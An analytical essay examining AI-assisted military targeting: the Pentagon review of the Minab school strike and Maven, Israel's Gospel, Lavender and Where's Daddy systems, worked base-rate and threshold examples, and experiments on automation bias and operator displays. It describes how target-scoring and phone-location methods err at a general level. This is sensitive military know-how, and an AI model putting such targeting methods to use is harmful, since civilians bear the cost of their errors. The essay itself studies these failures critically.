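On 19 September, Bloomberg reported on the unreleased Pentagon review. According to CCTV's Chinese summary, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), investigators blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

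If the staff did expect this, automation bias led them to take the lack of a flag as reassurance. But if Maven did not compare the record with newer material, the lack of a flag was no evidence that the record was current, just as the missing voice match was uninformative when nobody had spoken.

Palantir is right that the DIA and Central Command, not the company, were responsible for the record. But its reply doesn't settle whether Maven's training or display gave users a reason to think the software checked for stale data. Users could easily believe that if a screen shows a ten-year-old entry in the same format as a drone detection from the same day.

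The CNN and Bloomberg accounts could both be true, but if the databases already warned that records were old, staff had less reason to rely on Maven for the same warning. Perhaps senior officers saw the warnings and the staff who worked in Maven did not. It is unclear whether Maven displayed them. What to fix depends on whether the warning was missing, which would be a design fault, or a commander chose to override it.

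### What could have prevented it

If the 2019 note had reached the target database and described the building as a school, it would probably have prevented the strike. Military experts told Albergotti that a site known to be a school would have come off the list. A note about unexplained changes would have been less likely to help, because it might have joined thousands of records awaiting an update. Connecting the tools also does not protect a building that no analyst has noticed.

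Displaying the date of each record would probably not have been enough if CNN's sources are right, because commanders already had warnings that the intelligence was old. An old date shows that a record may be wrong, but not what is at the site now, so a warning that appears on thousands of targets doesn't identify which of them is a school. The date might have helped a more junior reviewer who never saw the databases' warnings, or it might have worked if the software had kept stale targets off the list until somebody checked them. This counts against relying only on the kind of display change that the Vincennes case suggested.

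**A fresh image** is the most convincing of the five, because it would have worked without the note. The New York Times reports that when DIA data is old, officers are supposed to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Albergotti calls the changes at Minab subtle. That may be true of a new wall, but a painted sports field and dozens of children in a yard are easy to notice, at least for someone looking for signs of civilian use.

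The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the military used seven-year-old imagery. If so, the image was taken around 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play area had appeared. Staff would then either have failed to recognise the school in the image or have used the image only to fix the coordinates. Either failure could happen again even if the image were only a day old.

The law of war requires attackers to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch regards the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to do so. The target wasn't moving and commercial images of it were available, which supports that view.

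Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts reduced Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists from ten people to one. Over 20 eight-hour days before the war, ten specialists could have spent about 96 minutes on each of the first day's roughly 1,000 targets, while one could have spent less than ten. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the cuts went against the advice of senior officers and that the Pentagon may partly reverse them.

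Extra reviewers would have helped only if they had looked beyond the target record. Staff had already reviewed the building several times, and more people reading the same entry would probably have agreed with it. Specialists in civilian harm are more likely to ask who uses a building. The Pentagon's civilian-protection office had also been updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites until cuts stopped that work, according to Wes Bryant, who worked there. But Bryant told AP that staff knew the list was out of date while he worked there. The cuts may have removed a late chance to catch the error, but they can't explain why it went uncorrected from about 2016.

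The United States could have struck more slowly, since it chose when to start the war and how many targets to hit on the first day. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The first day's pace was roughly three times that average. Commanders could have postponed strikes on fixed sites with old records, but this would have left some bases intact for longer and given the Guards time to move people and equipment.

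More time would not necessarily have led anyone to correct the record, which was still wrong seven years after the analyst's note. But even a short delay could have saved many of the children by chance, because schools were already closing and parents were on their way. A missile that evening would still have hit a civilian building because of the same mistake, but probably an almost empty one.

US procedure already provided for vetting by outside analysts, which might have combined several of these remedies. The Decoder reports that vetting remains optional and that it is unclear whether Central Command requested it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip it on the first day of a campaign. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that, given the operation's speed and scale, older targets may not have had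 updated vetting.

### Central Command's new checks

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, The Yeshiva World reports. The software can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. These functions partly provide the check for stale data that some staff had wrongly assumed Maven already performed. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

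How much the new check adds depends on the sources it uses. The Minab entry may well have been internally consistent, because it described a military building at coordinates that had once been inside a military base. A model that compared the entry only with documents based on it would probably have found nothing wrong. That result would have had a likelihood ratio close to 1, like a second write-up of the same intercept, but it could have made the reviewers more confident.

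A recent image or a school's website is much better evidence because it doesn't come from the target record. Reuters found that the Minab school had been online for years, and it also appeared in a scan of Iranian business listings. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person for review. This check would probably have flagged the Minab school. It would work less well for a village clinic with no website, and an army could label a barracks as a school to protect it. Online information can also go out of date during a war, especially in a country that shuts down the internet, as Iran did on the first day.

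Suppose 10 of 1,000 planned targets are really civilian buildings. A check that catches eight of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990 targets would give reviewers about 58 files to examine. At an hour per file, ten people could finish in six hours. Two civilian buildings would remain among the 942 unflagged targets. The list would be much safer overall, but those two buildings could be in more danger than before if reviewers treated the absence of a flag as clearance. A check that used only the old records might catch none of the ten, and reviewers could still treat unflagged targets as cleared.

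The Yeshiva World's account gives no error rate for the new checks. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts. The military would need a new test, because the software has changed since then and judging what a building is used for is a different task. It could test the software on sites whose use is known to have changed, provide only the old entries and the outside sources it would normally have, and count how many changes it finds. Minab alone would be a poor test case, since developers updated the software with that mistake in mind.

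Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases. If it flags a building as a probable school, someone still has to change the target record, or the same entry can reappear on the next list. An analyst had noticed the problem at Minab in 2019, but the observation stayed in a separate tool.

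## Israel's scoring of people and buildings, and its use of intercepted calls

The target record in the Minab case had the right location but the wrong description. When the target is a person, the location can be wrong too, because people move and lend each other their phones. Israeli intelligence officers have described software used to identify and locate targets during the war in Gaza, which began after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. Gospel proposed buildings to strike, Lavender scored residents for suspected membership of an armed group, and Where's Daddy alerted officers when a listed person reached a certain place, often his family's home. The Israeli military says its tools only help analysts, who must examine every target independently.

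### Buildings, people and places

Israel's military, the IDF (2024), describes Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as a tool that combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to examine. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Gospel draws on hundreds of algorithms. One searches satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer said such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while the software produced 100 a day in 2021.

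Gospel could correctly link a building to Hamas without showing that the building was a military target. An officer told +972 Magazine, in *‘A mass assassination factory’*, that in earlier wars he and his colleagues had to look for high-rises with half a floor they could attribute to Hamas. A former official said that every building in Gaza had something of Hamas in it. If so, a program that looked for such links would almost never be wrong about them, but a link would be very weak evidence of military use, because buildings without military use would be about as likely to have one.

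*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its sister site Local Call, revealed the Lavender system. Six anonymous intelligence officers told Abraham that it rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Another system, Where's Daddy, then tracked the people Lavender had listed. Human Rights Watch (2024) confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but could not confirm other technical details.

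A strike on a person depends on separate judgements about who he is, where he is and whether to attack. Software can correctly identify a man as a member of Hamas but place him in the wrong house. Even correct information about his identity and location doesn't establish how many children are in the house with him.

### How the software scores a person

In February 2023 the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, lectured at Tel Aviv University on a tool for finding "new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or another tool built on the same technology, and identifies its method as positive-unlabelled learning.

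Staff start with a list of people they believe are militants. Everyone else goes into the training data without a label, including any militants the staff haven't found. The program learns which features are more common among the people listed than in the general population, then scores each person by how closely they resemble those listed. A book by Yossi Sariel, then Unit 8200's commander, gives such examples as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

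Some of these features probably became much weaker evidence once the war began. Within two months, the war had displaced 1.7 million people, most of Gaza's population, so a change of address hardly distinguished a militant from his neighbours. People also lost their phones or passed them on. A program trained on peacetime data might have given civilians higher scores because they had fled.

The scores also depend on who is on the original list. A person who worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A program trained on that list could work as designed and still propose more civil defence workers.

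A program of this kind can rank people well, so Human Rights Watch goes a little too far when it writes that the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". But the program's training data contain no confirmed civilians, so the developers can't use them to calculate how often it flags civilians by mistake. They have to check a sample by hand, and a rating of 90 is only a raw score until they do.

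### Lowering the threshold

The Unit 8200 officer said in his lecture, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, the military attacked at a lower threshold. The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. B. said that when the definition was broad, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

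An invented example shows why. Suppose a program scores a million people, of whom 20,000 belong to an armed group.

| Threshold | Members listed | Others listed | All candidates | Share wrong | Share wrong among those just added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10% | – |
| 80 | 13,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 28% | 50% |
| 70 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 50% | 79% |

Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 finds 7,000 more members but also adds 15,000 people who are not members. Even at 70, the program correctly leaves out more than 98% of non-members, but members are such a small share of the people scored that half of those on the list are not members.

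The last column matters most when an officer lowers the threshold because he has run out of targets. He has already used the names that scored above 90, so his next strikes will all come from the names added by the lower threshold. At a threshold of 80, half of those added names are wrong, compared with 28% of the whole list.

A headquarters could compensate for a lower threshold by requiring more evidence for people with lower scores. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that unless a model's identification is nearly certain, staff should corroborate it with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. B.'s account suggests the opposite happened, because the pressure for more targets both lowered the threshold and discouraged long checks.

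### 90% of what?

Abraham's sources said the military approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred randomly chosen candidates by hand and found the system 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas. "90% accurate" could describe very different lists, as the same invented population shows.

| What is right 90% of the time | Candidates | How many are wrong |
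|---|---|---|
| The names on the list | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| The program's answers about members | 18,000 members, plus any others it lists | Impossible to tell |
| Its answers about members, and also its answers about non-members | 116,000 | 98,000, or 84% |

Accuracy across all million people would be even less informative. A program that listed nobody would be right about 98% of them.

The check that Abraham describes seems to be the kind in the table's first row, which is the most useful to a reviewer. An error rate of 10% would imply 3,700 mistakes on a list of 37,000. Sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could easily be anywhere from 7% to 13%, which would mean roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people.

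The result also applies only to the threshold at which staff drew the sample. If they drew it when the threshold was high, the names they added later were probably wrong more often. The reported totals give some reason to suspect this. A list of 37,000 that was 90% correct would contain 33,300 militants, while +972 Magazine cites an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in Gaza. Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group, so 33,300 is possible, but only if the system found nearly every member of both groups.

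The measured accuracy also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. Hamas governed Gaza and employed police officers and clerks, so a link to Hamas is much weaker evidence that someone is a militant than membership of its military wing. One of Abraham's sources asked whether somebody who helped Hamas without a salary, or had left it years ago, was an operative. Two careful analysts could answer differently and so report different accuracy rates for the same list.

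The military could have updated the 90% figure by checking whom its strikes killed. In earlier wars, intelligence staff did this partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. Abraham reports that, to save time, staff dropped these checks for junior suspects marked using AI, and often did not know whether the target himself had died. Without that information, the military could not tell whether the list was becoming less accurate.

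### From a name to a house

Officers said the surveillance systems automatically linked people to their family homes and tracked thousands of people at once. One officer told +972 Magazine that he added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. An alert from Where's Daddy was in effect only a cue, but B. said a marked man became a target as soon as he was at home.

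The alert shows at most where a phone is, not who is carrying it. Human Rights Watch points out that locating a phone by cell tower gives only an approximate position, and that power cuts and damage to Gaza's network would have made this less accurate. According to B., Hamas members often gave their phones to a son, an older brother or some other man, and these cases made up most of Lavender's mistakes.

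Targets can also leave a building before it is bombed. One officer described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. By the time the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., he had moved elsewhere with his family, and two other families with children were in the building. Another check just before the strike might have revealed this, but officers said they sometimes made one and sometimes didn't.

In the invented example, 9,000 of the 10,000 people above the highest threshold are members. Suppose 85% of those members still carry the tracked phone, and 80% of those are still in the house when the bomb lands. Then only 6,120 of 10,000 strikes would hit the person they were meant for, although the list is 90% accurate. The real drop could be smaller, because Lavender's 10% of errors may already include some of the phones that members passed on to other people.

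The Washington Post describes a check that could have caught both problems. The military obtained real-time photos of people inside their homes, by a method the newspaper's source would not describe, and compared them with pictures in the Lavender database. The matches appeared accurate, but a face match can confirm only a person's identity, not whether the database is right about him. Some soldiers worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members.

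The software estimated how many people were in a target's house by taking the number who lived there before the war and reducing it by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left. A house with ten residents in a half-empty neighbourhood therefore counted as five people. Even if this method is right on average, it can be badly wrong for a single house, especially when displaced families crowd in together. A source told Abraham that the military once bombed a house without knowing that several families were hiding inside.

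The Post reports a similar formula from a campaign against about 50 buildings. The unit used the phones connecting to a nearby tower to estimate how many people remained in a district, and a building showed green if its estimated occupancy was 25% or less. The estimate missed small children without phones and adults whose batteries had run out. The baseline may also have been poor. Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military had posted online, apparently by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm what the military used them for.

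### The dispute over 20-second checks

B. told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect and checked dozens a day. He listened to a voice to make sure the target was a man, since Hamas's military wing has no women, and described himself as a "stamp of approval". The 20 seconds covered only the identity check, and a strike was still subject to an assessment of civilian harm.

This check could catch only women who had been listed by mistake. If 300 of the 1,000 wrong names in the invented example were women, removing them would raise the list's accuracy from 90% to about 93%. The other 700 would stay on the list, because a male voice does not distinguish a policeman from a militant. The check also could not detect that a target had given his phone to his brother, because the officer would have needed a recording of the target's voice for comparison.

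The military rejects this account. In its statement, published in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. In its own account, the IDF adds that analysts must check each suggestion against its sources, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander decides on the strike. It says a listing in Lavender cannot be the only basis for a target. The military also says it weighs expected civilian harm separately for every strike, whereas two of Abraham's sources described a fixed allowance of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior suspect.

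Kahn and colleagues take a third position in their 2026 study of automation bias. They consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide, and attribute the use of Lavender to the confidence levels that commanders accepted. Their source is the Washington Post investigation, which only partly supports them. The Post reported that vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, but also that at the start of the war the military cut the human-derived evidence required for a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration, and another person said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male.

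All of the officers' testimony is anonymous, and some of the same people may have spoken to both publications. The sources also disagree about timing. One told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only a week or two, but others said the blanket approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks into the war. But Abraham says in GIJN's *+972 and Local Call* that his sources include both whistleblowers and people who consider everything Israel did in the war justified. The latter have little reason to invent accounts of careless checks. B. himself defended the software, saying he trusted it more than a soldier who had just lost a friend.

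The military's evidence is mainly its own rules, which don't show whether analysts followed them in a busy targeting room in October 2023. Its claim that it does not try to predict who is a militant is also hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture, whose slides show a program rating people by their similarity to known militants. Even if the lecture described another tool, it was still an Israeli tool that did what the military's statement denies. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not seem to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

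Neither the lecture nor Sariel's book shows how long anyone spent on a target. Logs of when officers opened and approved each file could show this, if the systems kept them and the military released them. Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that, without privileged access, it is hard to determine what part such software played in any particular strike.

The accounts are easier to reconcile if the checks varied in length. Some junior suspects probably did get checks of about 20 seconds early in the war, while other targets got hours. Kahn and colleagues may be right that commanders chose how much uncertainty to accept, but the length of the check was part of that choice. One officer who defended the practice told Abraham that it wasn't worth investing "manpower and time" in a junior militant.

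A rough calculation also suggests that a lack of staff does not fully explain such short checks. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers kept the targeting operation running around the clock. If each worked eight hours and only a third of them vetted candidates, they had 48,000 minutes a day. Over two weeks, that allows about 18 minutes for each of the 37,000 names. The real figure was probably lower, because the staff also had to vet buildings and the names won't have arrived evenly, but 20 seconds is less than a fiftieth of 18 minutes.

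According to the Post, analysts could often double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it. But the reports given to senior commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source, so commanders couldn't tell which targets most needed a second check. "Everything was treated as the same", a former senior official said, and he doubted that the people writing the reports always knew the difference.

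### Intercepted voices and phones

Speaker recognition can suggest who is talking on an intercepted call, while the phone's signal or satellite-positioning data can help locate the phone. The conversation may also help with location if the speaker mentions a street.

An Israeli intelligence officer told Fortune (2025) that the military uses Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate calls, texts and audio messages collected through mass surveillance. Staff can then cross-check the results with Israel's own systems. An error in a transcript can therefore enter a database, where it looks like any other fact. According to the Post, an internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language software misunderstood important slang. Hamas members used *batikh*, the word for watermelon, to mean a bomb, and the software could not tell when a speaker meant the fruit. Under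 Sariel, Unit 8200 had also cut its Arabic specialists, who were the most likely to notice such mistakes.

The best-known use of a voice tool in the war was in the search for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander in northern Gaza. The New York Times reported in 2025 that Israeli intelligence could not find him and believed he was hiding in the tunnels. Officers tried an AI audio tool on his intercepted calls, and it gave them an approximate location. An airstrike on 31 October 2023 killed him. Airwars found that it also killed more than 125 civilians.

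The officers already believed they were listening to Biari and needed the tool to locate him. Even a perfect voice match would not have made the location more precise. Location error matters greatly in a crowded district because the area to be searched or bombed grows with the square of the error. A circle with a radius of 30 metres covers about 2,800 square metres, and one with a radius of 300 metres covers a hundred times as much.

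There were other cases like Biari's. Fifteen intelligence officers spoke to +972 Magazine for *Bomb the area, gas the tunnels*, and one said that the estimated position of a commander underground could be off by tens and sometimes hundreds of metres. The military therefore bombed the whole area. In at least three major strikes, this killed scores of civilians and missed the commander. Two weeks before the attack on Biari, according to one of Abraham's sources, the military had authorised the killing of about 300 civilians to reach another commander, Ayman Nofal, whose position it knew only roughly. The strike killed Nofal.

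In such cases, a strike can kill everyone in the block even if the software reports its uncertainty accurately. The commander decides whether to bomb the whole area. An officer told +972 Magazine in 2023 that the military sometimes attacked on the basis of a wide cellular location to save time, when a little more effort would have given a more precise one.

Israel also used AI on intercepted communications before the 2026 war with Iran, mainly to decide which ones people should listen to. The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, describes how Israeli intelligence spent years eavesdropping on senior Iranian officials and watching Tehran through hacked traffic cameras, and relied increasingly on AI to sift the intercepts. This intelligence work led to the strike that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei,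 at his residence on the first day of the war.

That search had important advantages over scoring the population of Gaza. The Israelis knew who Khamenei was, so they did not need to infer his role from his contacts or how often he changed phones. They also had largely independent evidence from cameras and calls.

US officers estimate that analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence their forces typically collect. If software chooses that 4%, a call it wrongly includes wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, but nobody may ever hear a call it wrongly leaves out, even if an official mentions in it that his grandchildren are staying the night.

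## Experiments on what operators are shown

Israeli commanders read reports that did not show whether an algorithm or a human source had named the target. A different report might have led them to check more, but researchers cannot test that after the fact. In an experiment, they know the right answer to every trial, so they can change one feature of the screen and count the mistakes. Most of the relevant experiments tested a few dozen people at most, on tasks much simpler than approving a strike on a building. They still give better evidence than the incidents do about which displays help people catch a machine's error.

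### Organised information or a recommendation

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had 18 people pair enemy units with friendly units that could attack them, much as a Maven user picks a weapon for a target. Sometimes the participants worked without help. At other times the software either listed possible pairings with the relevant distances or recommended a decision. A recommendation could be a full ranking of the pairings, the top three, or only the best one. The software was right on 80% of trials in one condition and 60% in the other.

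People decided faster with the software than without it when it was right. At 80% reliability, the software's errors reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of recommendation than with organised information. At 60% reliability, errors reduced accuracy with both recommendations and organised information.

People who had seen the software succeed four times out of five probably stopped working out the answer themselves. People given only a list of distances still had to compare the options, which gave them a chance to notice a mistake. But the distances also came from a machine, and someone who reasons carefully from a wrong distance will still choose the wrong pairing.

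Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee fully reliable recommendations to organise the information instead, or to give users tools for inspecting raw data. Their results support organising the information. The advice about raw data is plausible, but the experiment compared forms of support and did not test what happens when people gain or lose access to the raw data. Participants could also solve the task with the information provided, whereas a reviewer could not learn from a list of distances that a building has become a school.

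Pilots showed a similar pattern in a flight simulator. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared two displays for a system that detects ice on an aircraft. A status display describes the icing, while a command display shows the pilot what to do about it. Nine pilots used each display, nine flew without either, and each of the 27 made 20 approaches. Accurate information from either display improved pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than the pilots who had no display, especially with the command display.

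Wrong advice about icing can easily be worse than none. Stalls caused by wing ice and tail ice require nearly opposite control movements, so a pilot who obeys the wrong command makes the stall worse. If a status display wrongly shows "tail ice," the pilot still has to work out the response herself, and may notice while doing so that the aircraft isn't behaving as it would with ice on the tail.

Whether an imperfect aid is worth having depends on how often it is wrong and how much harm each error does. In a hypothetical case, reviewers are right 85% of the time without software. With software, they are right 95% of the time when it is right. When it is wrong, they are right 50% of the time if it gives a recommendation and 70% if it organises information.

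| Software is right | Accuracy with a recommendation | Accuracy with organised information | Accuracy without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90.5% | 92.5% | 85% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 85% |
| 60% | 77% | 85% | 85% |

With these numbers, a recommendation improves accuracy only if the software is right more than about 78% of the time, while organised information does so above 60%. A headquarters that wanted speed might still choose the recommendation if the software were right 90% of the time, giving up two percentage points of accuracy. To make that choice sensibly, it would have to know how its own reviewers perform when the software is wrong, which can't be worked out from the software's overall accuracy.

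### What a cue draws attention away from

A cue can cause mistakes even when it is correct. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues* (Yeh, Wickens and Seagull, 1998), 16 people, half of them Army personnel, searched for camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain displayed on the walls of a room. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. An arrow on the display pointed towards every tank and half the mines, but never towards a soldier, and a marker replaced the arrow once the target was in view.

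On one trial in ten, the scene also contained a nuclear device, close to either a tank or a soldier. The researchers made the device stand out more from the background than the other targets did, and told participants that reporting it took precedence over everything else. The device never had a cue either. Each person did 400 trials, 40 of them with a device.

The mines provide the clearest test of the cue's effect because they appeared both with and without an arrow. The arrow greatly shortened the search but did not significantly change accuracy. A cue on a neighbouring object seems to have made the nuclear device much harder to find. Participants found 72% of the devices near an uncued soldier, but only 53% of those near a cued tank.

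Every arrow pointed to a real target. Participants missed the more important device because the arrows had directed them elsewhere, as an analyst might miss a rocket launcher at a site the algorithms didn't flag. When participants did report the device on a trial with a tank, they did so slightly faster than they usually reported tanks. They probably either noticed the device early or went straight to the tank.

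The experiment's limit of one reported object per trial contributed to the effect, because participants who reported the tank could not go on to find the device. If they had been free to keep looking, they might have found more of the devices. Reviewers in a targeting cell with a long queue work in a similar way, moving on to the next candidate once they have confirmed one.

The comparison between 53% and 72% also has a weakness. Tanks always had a cue and soldiers never did, so some of the difference may be because a tank is easier to see and would have drawn attention anyway. Yeh and colleagues avoided this problem by using the mines when they measured search times, but they never put a nuclear device next to a mine. Placing devices near both cued and uncued mines would have shown how much of the gap came from the arrow.

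The experiment also tested a possible remedy, which was to line the symbols up with the terrain so that the marker sat on the target itself. Half the participants saw these aligned symbols, and the other half saw symbols at a fixed place on the display. Participants with the aligned symbols found more of the nuclear devices near soldiers. They also found more of the devices near tanks, where the cue was doing the harm, but that difference was not statistically significant. With eight people in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit.

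Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, studied cues that were sometimes wrong. Fifty-six people wearing augmented-reality headsets searched a room for one object among 48, having seen the object just before each trial. They searched without help or with one of three cues: an arrow, a small map that marked the object's position, or a picture of the object that stayed in view. The cues were always right for one group and wrong on 17% of trials for the other.

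The arrow and the map, which showed where to look, helped more than the picture did. But the cue that helped most was also the one people were most likely to follow without checking when it was wrong. Checking took almost no effort, because the participants knew what they were looking for and the object was right in front of them.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a good picture next to the software's label will be enough. A yellow box in Maven is a location cue, like the arrow, and as the boxes improve, reviewers have less reason to look hard at what is inside them. The picture cue helped less overall, but its users have to examine each object, which a reviewer deciding what to destroy should do anyway.

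Removing cues would be a poor remedy, because Kelley, McMahan and colleagues (2025) compared several designs for complex searches and found that providing some kind of cue was important. A targeting cell could keep its cues and ask reviewers to check the area outside the box before closing a file, since they might otherwise miss something such as an ambulance. The four reviewers in the first section had a total of 1,920 minutes a day for 400 candidates, and spending ten seconds per candidate on this check would take about 67 of those minutes. Whether ten seconds is enough would depend on how crowded the image is.

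### Telling people how reliable the system is

Soldiers can carry a small identification friend or foe (IFF) device that queries whoever they are aiming at. If it gets no friendly reply, it reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friendly soldier whose device has a dead battery.

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, gave 24 people a simulated combat identification task, with and without an automated aid. They varied the aid's reliability for everyone but told only half the participants what it was. They measured response bias, which here means readiness to shoot, regardless of how well a person can tell friends from enemies. People should be readier to shoot when the aid's "unknown" nearly always means an enemy than when the aid often fails to recognise friends.

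Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than those who had to guess it, which supports showing the figure on the screen. However, how much participants relied on the aid correlated with how much they trusted it, not with how reliable they believed it to be. A headquarters therefore can't assume that staff who know the correct figure are acting on it.

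A better response bias also doesn't make soldiers better at telling who is an enemy. If 80% of those who give no friendly reply are enemies, a soldier who shoots all of them will be wrong one time in five. Knowing the figure helps him decide how cautious to be on average, but he still needs to see a uniform or a face to judge the person in front of him.

The reliability figure can also be out of date. The meaning of "unknown" depends on how many friendly forces and civilians are nearby and how many transponders are working. A reliability figure from an earlier test would have misled the crew of the USS Gettysburg because the ship's IFF had an undetected fault.

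A figure that changes with the situation could help with this. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one on 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped the pilots detect and handle icing. Half of them knew only its overall reliability. The other half also had a display of the system's current confidence and how it had changed over time.

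The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the system's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. All the pilots in both groups were instructors, so inexperience doesn't explain why those without the updated display did worse.

An aid's overall accuracy can hide large differences between cases. Suppose an aid and a pilot working alone are each right 70% of the time. If the pilot knows only these figures, she has no reason to prefer the aid's answer to her own. But suppose the aid is right 95% of the time in half the cases and 45% in the other half, the pilot is right 70% of the time in both, and the display shows her which half she is in. She would then be right about 83% of the time if she followed the aid in the first half and her own judgement in the second.

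Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) argue more generally, in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, that people have to keep adjusting their trust in AI advice when a system's performance fluctuates or its output conflicts with other information. This is harder for a target reviewer than it was for McGuirl and Sarter's pilots. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel within seconds that the aircraft isn't recovering and try something else, but a reviewer gets no such signal before the missile lands and may never learn afterward who was in the building.

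Confidence scores are also unreliable when a reviewer most needs them. Thompson's radar software usually scored unfamiliar vehicles above its cut-off, so a live display of the scores would have reassured the user. A low score is a good reason to look further, but a high score is weak evidence that the program is right, because it comes from the same program that may have made the mistake.

### When access to the evidence helps

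These displays work only if someone checks the software's answer, and people are more willing to check when it is easy. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which 731 participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often participants accepted wrong answers.

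Earlier experiments had often found that explanations made no difference to how often people accepted an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that some of those explanations didn't make the answers much easier to check. In a maze task, for example, if studying the explanation takes as long as solving the maze, a person may as well accept the AI's answer or solve the maze herself.

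By the same logic, a link that opens the right frame of drone video in two seconds is much more useful than a reference number for a file at another agency, though a designer could describe both as access to the underlying data. The Army's goal for Maven allows an average of 72 seconds per decision. In that time, a reviewer could open several such links but probably could not retrieve any files from another agency. A maze is easy to check, however, because anyone can see whether a path runs into a wall. A reviewer looking at a blurred vehicle may learn nothing more by opening the video.

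*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* tested twelve military police soldiers in live-fire scenarios, using a rifle with a built-in identification aid. The soldiers wore goggles that let through different amounts of light, which changed how well they could see the target, and the aid was 100% reliable in some scenarios and 60% reliable in others. Both the goggles and the aid's reliability had a significant effect, as expected. A reviewer with a poor satellite image is in the position of a soldier wearing dark goggles, because she can see the evidence but can't get much from it.

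Evidence can expose a machine's mistake only if it is available and independent of that mistake, and if the reviewer opens and understands it. The experiments cover some of these conditions more thoroughly than others.

| Experiment | Evidence available besides the machine's output | Did people look at it? | Did they understand it? | Was it independent of the machine? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues | The whole landscape | Partly measured, from head movements | Measured for tanks and soldiers, which people had to identify as friend or foe | Yes |
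| Warden and colleagues | Every object in the room | Inferred from speed and accuracy | Not separated from looking | Yes |
| McGuirl and Sarter | The aircraft's response to the controls | Inferred from changes of response | Not separated from looking | Yes |
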